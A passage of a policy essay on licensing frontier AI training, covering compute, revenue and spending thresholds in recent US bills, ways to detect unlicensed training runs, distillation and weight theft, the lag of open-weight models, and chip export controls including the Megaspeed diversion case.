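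The weakness they take more seriously is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. A group that distils a strong model for a few million dollars stays well below a billion-dollar threshold, and they say they have no very good answer to this. The threshold can also cover a company that spends a billion dollars on research and produces only mediocre models. This is less harmful than shutting out a small start-up, since the company can at least afford to apply for a licence.

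### A laboratory with money but no sales

Revenue is easier to measure than research spending, and legislators have relied on it more. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under the draft, a "frontier developer" must have started training a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, have taken in more than $50 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that took in more than $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

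An independent laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, spend $2 billion on AI research in a year and begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP without ever having sold anything. The June draft would require nothing of it, because investors' money isn't revenue. Ilya Sutskever co-founded a real company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024 with the stated plan of releasing no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system.

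A revenue test can also miss a fast-growing company. If a company took in $40 million last year and $900 million this year, the draft would not cover it until January. When the draft appeared, almost no developers seemed to fall in the middle group, with revenue between $50 million and $500 million. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, nearly every developer was either "large" or not covered.

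Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that followed in July, dropped the revenue condition from its lowest tier. A developer becomes "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. The thresholds for the "very large" tier are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A developer has to meet both conditions, although a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the higher tiers as "keyed to" spending. The imaginary laboratory would therefore stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion.

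| Rule | Money test | Position of the laboratory with no sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | More than $1 billion of AI research spending in a year | Fully covered |
| California's SB 53 | More than $500 million of revenue for "large" developers | Covered, with the lighter duties |
| June 2026 draft | More than $50 million of revenue to be covered at all | Not covered |
| July 2026 FRONTIER Act | Revenue and spending together for the higher tiers | Covered, in the lowest tier |

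A small change to the July bill would fix this. If either high revenue or high spending were enough to qualify, the laboratory would move up to the tier that matched its budget. The rule still wouldn't apply to ordinary large companies, because every tier also requires a training run above 10^26 operations.

Both House texts count affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory inside a rich parent company couldn't escape by having no sales of its own. But they define an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is probably a drafting mistake, but one that a company's lawyers would look for.

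### Why a capability line comes too late for a training licence

A law could instead require a licence based on what a model can do, such as guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. This criterion comes closest to what people fear. It would cover a dangerous model even if it cost little to build, and exempt an expensive model that was harmless.

Applying a capability threshold requires testing the model, and a regulator deciding whether a training run may begin has no model to test. Testing partly trained versions helps only a little because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may not yet be settled. By the time testing is conclusive, the developer already has the weights. A capability threshold can therefore govern release, but a licence to train must depend on something the regulator can know beforehand, such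 as planned compute or spending.

The regulator could use the developer's previous model as a guide. If that model came close to having a dangerous ability, the developer would need permission to train a stronger one. This works for an established company that improves its models step by step, but not for a newcomer with no earlier model, or when an ability appears suddenly.

If the need for a licence depends on what a model can do, someone has to test the model, and in practice that is often its developer. When finding a dangerous ability means applying for a licence, a developer has a reason not to look very hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a serious flaw, because the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. Tests can also lead to a licence requirement for a model that answers difficult biology questions but would be no use in a real laboratory,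 and miss a model whose dangerous skill nobody thought to test.

Legislators can reduce these problems by setting two thresholds. The first, based on compute or spending, determines which developers must test their models, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by not finding out what its model can do. The second, based on the test results, determines whether a model may be released. An outside tester would still need to check that the developer had tested the model properly.

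### Just below the line

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a licence costs $40 million and adds a six-month delay, and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A developer training a 400-billion-parameter model could cut its training text from 42 trillion tokens to 41 trillion. That would reduce the compute to 9.84 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer would not need a licence, and the model would be almost as good. If the threshold were based on revenue, a company heading for $510 million could postpone $15 million of sales until January to stay below it.

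Worse, a spending threshold can discourage safety work. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation towards its thresholds, so a developer spending just under $1 billion could stay under that amount by testing its models less. Excluding both costs would remove this incentive, but companies might then relabel other spending as safety work.

The more a rule demands of developers above its threshold, the harder they will try to stay below it. Disclosure laws can make the change less abrupt by adding duties in steps, as the House texts do. A licence is harder to divide into steps because a company either has permission or doesn't. A licensing law could still require developers to register any training run above a third of the threshold. The regulator would then see which developers were staying just below the threshold, and could investigate a company whose runs kept ending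 at 98 percent of it.

### Moving the line

Epoch AI concludes that a law with a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. An amendment to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to raise the threshold automatically. The bill would have covered only models that met the compute threshold and used at least $100 million of compute in training, so that falling prices wouldn't bring in ever smaller developers. But if the price of compute halved, a $100 million training run would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer cover it, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

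Under the June draft, the director of CAISI would have to recommend each year, starting by January 2028, whether to update the main definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's law has a similar provision. The July bill goes further and lets a Commerce Department official change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, with a review at least every two years. Changes could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, which gives companies time to adjust but is long compared with the few months between o1 and o3-mini.

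Under the FRONTIER Act, that official could only raise the thresholds. This makes sense if the purpose is to keep the law focused on a few leading companies, whose training runs keep growing. But if the purpose is to control a particular dangerous ability, better training methods are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. The Act tells the official to take advances in efficiency into account, but gives no power to lower the threshold in response.

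The EU AI Act is more flexible. The European Commission can amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified that way. Designation could cover a powerful distilled model that falls below every numerical threshold. It would work less well for a licence, because a developer that had stayed below the published threshold might learn only after training that it needed permission.

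## Finding unlicensed training, and how long a threshold holds

A developer that ignores a licensing law won't report its training run, so the state has to find it. The state could probably find a run at today's frontier, but detection gets harder as developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute.

### The size of a threshold run

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second and performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second during training. Over 100 days, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, therefore takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

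Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the price of an H100 at $25,000. At that price the 29,000 chips would cost about $720 million, and servers and networking would roughly double the total. A developer could rent the chips for much less, but it would need 69 million chip-hours. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 of these chips draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling. At that rate 29,000 would draw 47 megawatts, as much as 39,000 American homes.

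The largest legal data centres could finish a run of this size quickly. The biggest AI data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could do it in about four days. A regulator therefore has to check what declared sites are doing as well as find undeclared ones.

### Chip records and cloud customers

The best place to start looking for unlicensed training is the factory where AI chips are made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With these companies' cooperation, a government could record each new chip and require every later owner to report a sale.

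Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than 30 threshold runs at once, though these chips are probably scattered among many owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking just for large sites.

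A reporting rule would require data-centre operators to declare their sites, their chips and any customer whose use passed a set amount. A customer renting 29,000 chips for 100 days would be hard to overlook. But the same developer could appear as several smaller customers of different cloud companies. Each company would therefore have to establish who was really paying, and a regulator would have to add up the reports. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that only two included identity checks by compute providers.

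Outsiders already do some of this work without legal powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use. A regulator that could demand invoices should be able to make considerably better estimates.

### Satellites and power meters

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites use the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule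 out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records can reveal smaller sites. Most businesses use far more power by day than by night, while training continues around the clock. Parshall finds that even 16 chips on their own meter would usually stand out. Utilities have experience with this kind of search. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what 16 chips draw. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the amount recorded on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

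A power meter can also help check a declared data centre. In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Answering customers' questions produces no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. With a full day of readings, it caught at least 87 percent of runs even against the most effective disguise tested. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute.

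These results come from simulated power readings. Other work with a similar pattern of power use could set off the detector, and detecting a training run doesn't prove that it needed a licence. Still, a site's energy use roughly limits how large a run it could have done. With H100s, 10^26 FLOP takes about 113 gigawatt-hours, so an H100 site that used a tenth of that could not have completed a run of that size. As chips become more efficient, the same energy allows a larger run.

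### Why chips are harder to control than plutonium

Proposals to limit who may build advanced AI borrow from nuclear non-proliferation, which depends on controlling a scarce material. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) summarises the case for controlling compute similarly: it can be detected and measured, states can deny people access to it, and few companies supply it. Chips also need constant power and soon become outdated, so a hidden stockpile loses value faster than hidden plutonium would.

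But physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough. The number of chips needed for a given AI ability might fall tenfold in a year. If it fell that fast every year, the 29,000 chips would become 2,900 after one year and 29 after three, even if the chips never improved. Chips also have millions of lawful uses, so merely owning them is no sign of wrongdoing.

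AI models also differ from bombs in that anyone who has a trained model can copy it, whereas every bomb needs its own plutonium. Controlling chips can therefore prevent or delay a training run, but does little to contain the model afterwards. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) argues that it may be impossible to prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

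### The 2023 argument that falling costs defeat enforcement

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued mainly from the falling cost of training. Malicious developers would ignore the law, they said, so the state would have to monitor data centres. As training became cheaper, the state would have to monitor ever smaller ones, which would require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented international cooperation. They thought licensing could delay the problem by a few years at most.

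Kapoor and Narayanan's example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or 552,960 chip-hours. At the rental prices Kapoor and Narayanan quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, the training would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They put the cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less.

Falcon was a useful model that was already cheap to train, but it was well behind the frontier. If its chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, the training run used about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/80 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and 1/400 of the 10^26 threshold. A licence aimed at the frontier would not have applied to it. Falcon is evidence that existing abilities become cheap to reproduce, but not that anybody can secretly build a model with new ones.

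Frontier costs, by contrast, have risen since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to show that the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did, after inflation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used in frontier runs has been growing fivefold a year. The final run is also a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments and other research.

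Followers can avoid much of that expense because the leaders have already found out what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that each level of ability would get cheaper to reach, but they said less about the frontier, where rising costs have made a secret training run harder to finance and hide.

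### How long a threshold holds

Suppose a certain ability costs C to train today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs C/r^t. Someone with a budget of B can afford it once C/r^t = B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years.

If the cost has to fall from $1 billion to $1 million, C/B is 1,000, and the wait is 6.3 years if r is 3 or 3 years if r is 10. Because the formula uses logarithms, even a large error in the starting cost changes the wait little. If the ability costs $2 billion today instead of $1 billion, the wait grows by only 0.6 years at r = 3 and 0.3 years at r = 10. The wait depends much more on r.

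Two kinds of progress contribute to r. Better software and training data reduce the compute needed, and better chips reduce the price of compute. Rahman gives the chip factor as 1.37 a year. The software factor is very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports rates of 16 to 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025, compared with an older estimate of 3 based on the initial training of models from 2012 to 2023. Its forecast for the following year is about 20, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. The table multiplies each software estimate by 1.37.

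| Estimate of software progress | Software factor per year | r with better chips | Years from $1 billion to $100 million | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older trend, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 13.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| MIRI's expectation | 20 | 27 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| MIRI's highest estimate | 60 | 82 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The highest estimates probably exaggerate what a small group could do by itself. They rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests, and they include gains from imitating stronger models. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. A group without access to a stronger model couldn't use this method.

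Some improvements also help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In the experiments, moving from an older design to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. From this work Epoch AI derives a software factor of 2.23 a year at 10^23 FLOP, which would lengthen the wait for the $1 million group to 6.2 years. But the calculation extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude of compute and leaves out gains from better data.

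Two to five years therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a group with $1 million. An organisation with $100 million would probably wait less than two. Kapoor and Narayanan's "few years" still looks about right, or even too long. However, they also mentioned an image-recognition task that had become only 44 times cheaper in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year.

A threshold set in FLOP can stop covering the abilities it was meant to cover long before that much computation gets much cheaper. Only better chips lower the price of 10^26 FLOP, and at a yearly gain of 1.37 times in computation per dollar, they take more than seven years to cut it tenfold. But better software reduces the FLOP needed for the same ability. If it does so by a factor of 10 a year, the threshold would have to fall to 10^25 after one year to cover that ability.

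### Training spread over many sites

Unlicensed training would be harder to detect if developers didn't need a large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several computing clusters, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute the hardware. Both are difficult because the chips must exchange updates constantly, and ordinary internet links are thousands of times slower than the connections between chips in one building.

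A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it for many steps on its own data before sharing a compressed summary of the changes. The sites average these changes and continue training from the result. Because the copies drift apart between exchanges, some of the work is wasted, and the waste grows with the number of sites. Each site also needs enough memory for the whole model.

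The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. It used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and matched Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The sites spent 94.5 percent of their time computing rather than waiting for one another, so the method works at that scale. But the run used only about 1/200 of the compute needed to reach the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B.

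Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined and wealthy developer could pass existing thresholds this way, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. The simulations rely on experiments with far fewer sites and smaller models, and nobody has published a run close to the simulated scale.

Parshall estimated how many inspections it would take to find such a network if each site were inside a larger business that masked its power use. About 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips. A two-year run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 of them, so a random visit has a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one. After n visits, the chance of having found at least one is 1 − (1 − 130/235,000)^n. This reaches 95 percent at about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. Allowing small groups of chips to hide in much larger businesses raises the number:

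| Size of the hidden run | Inspections a year for a 95 percent chance of finding it within two years |
|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | about 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 6,700 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 40,000 |

For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, conducts about 30,000 inspections a year. Smaller runs are harder to find because they need fewer sites. If after one year software progress lets developers reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, the inspectors' work grows about sixfold. The estimates also assume that inspectors recognise every hidden site they visit, that nobody uses off-grid power, and that the government already knows about all the large data centres.

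Some detection methods depend less on the size of a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even if developers divided training among small clusters. A hidden network needs electricians and repair staff, any of whom might talk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more sceptical, and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to grow. On the evidence up to 2026, the more immediate problem is that useful training runs are getting smaller.

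### Can a licence both leak and stifle competition?

Kapoor and Narayanan made both complaints, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it is very hard for both to be true at once. He conceded that a law could harm other developers' efforts without stopping enough of them.

That exception matters most if the developers who evade the law are also the most dangerous. Suppose 20 organisations want to train a risky kind of model. Eighteen are careful, each with a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and two are reckless, each with a 30 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 55 percent. If a licensing law makes the careful 18 give up while the reckless two carry on illegally, that chance falls only to 51 percent, and customers lose every law-abiding supplier.

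Mowshowitz's objection is stronger if the evaders are no more dangerous than anybody else. If each of the 20 has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 64 percent. If only two evade the law, the risk falls to 10 percent, so the law would achieve a great deal even though some evade it. Critics who make both complaints need to show that evaders are also the most dangerous, or that one evader is enough to do most of the damage.

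The two complaints may also apply to different levels of ability. At the frontier, a training run costs too much and takes too many chips for most developers who would break the law, so a licence is fairly enforceable and could keep lawful rivals out. A few years later, the same ability may be cheap enough to build in secret. If the law still requires a licence for it, honest start-ups have to apply while others build without one. If the regulator drops the requirement, competition recovers, but the law no longer limits who can build systems with that ability.

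### What a delay of a few years is worth

The formula overstates what a licence achieves, because people with small budgets have to wait even without one. A licence adds delay only for somebody who could pay for a run but couldn't hide it. Let H be the cost of the largest run a developer could hide. An organisation with a larger budget, B, that is willing to break the law has to wait until the cost of the run falls to H instead of B. The extra delay is ln(B/H)/ln(r) years.

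Suppose B is $100 million and H is $5 million. The licence then delays the organisation by 2.1 years if r is 4.1, and by 1.1 years if r is 13.7. It does not delay a group with $1 million, which could hide any run it could afford. Better detection lowers H, but halving H adds only about three to six months to the delay. All these delays end early if somebody publishes or steals the weights of a suitable model.

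The value of a year or two's delay depends on how people use it. Suppose a model that helps design dangerous viruses would become widely available in one year without licensing and in three years with it, and that better vaccines and screening will take four years. Licensing then cuts the period without protection from three years to one. If the defences need ten years, the period falls only from nine years to seven. If nobody is working on them, the danger merely arrives later. During the delay, the public also goes without the benefits of what the excluded developers would have made.

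A longer delay would require slower progress in software as well as limits on training. Peter Barnett argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Rahman considers a strict treaty under which software efficiency improves by 50 percent a year and the price-performance of chips by 6 percent. At those rates r is 1.59, and the cost of an ability that takes $1 billion to train today would fall to $1 million in about 15 years. But to enforce such a treaty, governments would have to monitor what researchers study and publish, which is far more intrusive than licensing large training runs.

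## Copied models and developers abroad

Even if the state found every training run in its territory, people without a licence could still get AI abilities that require one. They could download a published model, train a copy on a licensed model's answers, steal its weights, or use a foreign developer's model.

### Published weights

A law can stop a domestic company from publishing a model's weights, because the company has offices, bank accounts and a lot to lose. It can also forbid websites from hosting the file and businesses from building on it. It can do little about copies that people have already downloaded, since the model runs without contacting its maker. People can also remove the safeguards inside the model. In a November report with the House committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of doing this to a leading open model at a few thousand dollars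 of compute.

An American licence requirement doesn't bind a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights. Congress could forbid Americans to use the model, but criminals would ignore the ban and foreigners wouldn't be subject to it. The committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

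### Copying through customer accounts

Distillation requires only a model's answers, which another developer can collect by signing up as a customer. According to the committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had distilled American models using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide a customer's location.

A licence could require developers to check who their customers are and to limit how much each can use. Limits on single accounts achieve little by themselves, because a copier can use many accounts. If each account may draw 10 million tokens a day, a hundred accounts can collect 10 billion in ten days. The developer therefore has to work out which accounts belong together, perhaps from their payments or similar questions. No law can recall answers that a copier has already stored, and ordinary users also publish many answers.

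Safeguards seem to slow copying. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

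### Stolen weights

The weights of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could send them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in 22 hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the theft would take three months, and somebody would probably notice. That limit still allows roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, which is enough for internal testing but not for a popular service.

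A licence could require such limits, and inspectors could check them before any theft. After a theft, the police can pursue an employee or a domestic buyer, but not a foreign intelligence service. A thief can also take a model before its release, so the developer may lose its whole lead over competitors at once.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. In its latest overall measure, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January.

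Open-weight models used to lag much further behind the best closed models. TIME reported in 2024 that Epoch AI put the lag at about a year, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 16 months to match the first GPT-4. Epoch AI found a lag of three months in October 2025, and the lag has grown slightly since then. It is longer for hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier found four to seven months.

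| Measured | Ability | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | General | TIME, citing Epoch AI | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI did not have its index in 2024, so some of the drop from twelve months to three may come from the change of method. The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index that put Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, 3.4 months behind. But CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

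*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests, which developers can train for, and by eight to ten months on private ones. Four months may therefore underestimate the lag in general ability. These figures exclude the stronger models that leading developers have not released, so those developers' lead over open models is longer still.

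### How long a licence can keep an ability exclusive

A licence can keep an ability in approved hands only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. If open models trail by four months, a licence that binds only American developers can protect a new general ability for about four months. It might protect a new hacking ability for six or seven months. The House committee gives an example in which the wait was five months. The developer of Mythos Preview, an American model, considered it too dangerous for general release. In September 2026, a report by another developer, or possibly the same one, found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview could.

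Waiting for a licence can use up these months. If approval takes three months and foreign developers carry on as before, the approved model reaches the public only one month before its open equivalent. However, a foreign developer that relies on distillation can't copy a model until it can query that model, so delaying the release would delay the copy. Because copying depends on access, better protection against distillation and theft could lengthen the lag.

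A few extra months are useful if defenders can finish their work in that time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. Software companies that had a few months' warning of this ability could prepare to deliver fixes faster.

Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve this problem, because the developers who matter are abroad, but it would be necessary to cover similar models built at home. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the European threshold and the American ones. The model scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which used perhaps 86 times as much compute. Some of the difference is due to Grok 4 being half a year older, since the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over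 time.

### Chinese models inside American companies

American companies already depend on models that no American licence would have covered. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the House report, in which the Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar found that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairmen's main examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

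IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports information that Airbnb and DoorDash supplied about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. It estimated that replacing one would take six months, but said it could abandon most of the others almost immediately.

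Neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so a regulator checking invoices would have found nothing. Anysphere had built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, testing the models systematically, and creating an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned the origin of Composer 2 from such a list. It would be much less useful against someone trying to hide a model's origin, because people can rename and retrain open models.

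They also want a national effort to build American open-weight models, because American developers offer nothing that matches the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. A licence that stopped American developers from publishing capable models would be hard to combine with that effort, and would give companies that want a model they can run themselves even more reason to choose a Chinese one. The report is a warning from politicians who want to compete with China, but the companies' own figures support its main finding. Those figures aren't evidence that using the models harmed anyone, and running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

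### Using chips to reach developers abroad

The US government can't license a developer in Beijing, but it can restrict who gets American chips. It has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers got around this partly by renting chips in other countries, and a new rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, says the rule brings the limits on remote access closer to those on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

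Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre can also need a licence to switch its existing chips to such customers. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

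Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its rating is 16,000 and the limit equals about 750 H100s. At typical training speeds, that many chips would need about seven months to repeat Kimi K2.5's training and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

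The limit is therefore low enough to obstruct even the efficient Chinese developers. It applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work over a network. A developer might try to evade it by renting 700 chips at each of ten apparently unconnected sites, and no single operator would see the whole arrangement.

The same rule abolished the export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had created that classification in January 2025 as part of a broader regulation. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the regulation. American policy now relies much more on controlling chips than on controlling the models people make with them.

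The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and The Business Times reports that the company expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing power overseas. Suppose each new Moonshot model matches the American frontier of four months earlier. Just before the next release, its best model would be ten months behind if it releases every six months, and 16 months behind if it releases once a year. Other Chinese developers would fill some of the gap by releasing models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

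### The servers that Megaspeed bought

Export controls work only if chips stay where the buyer says they are. In three years, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN investigation summarised in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Nvidia says it cut the company off in 2025. But Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia's chips since then.

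On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department accused a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, of working with Megaspeed to divert servers to China, according to AsiaOne's *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the servers were worth about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say Shao used his companies to hide who the real customers were, and that the smugglers kept non-working replicas to show American inspectors after the real servers had gone to China. No court has yet ruled on these charges.

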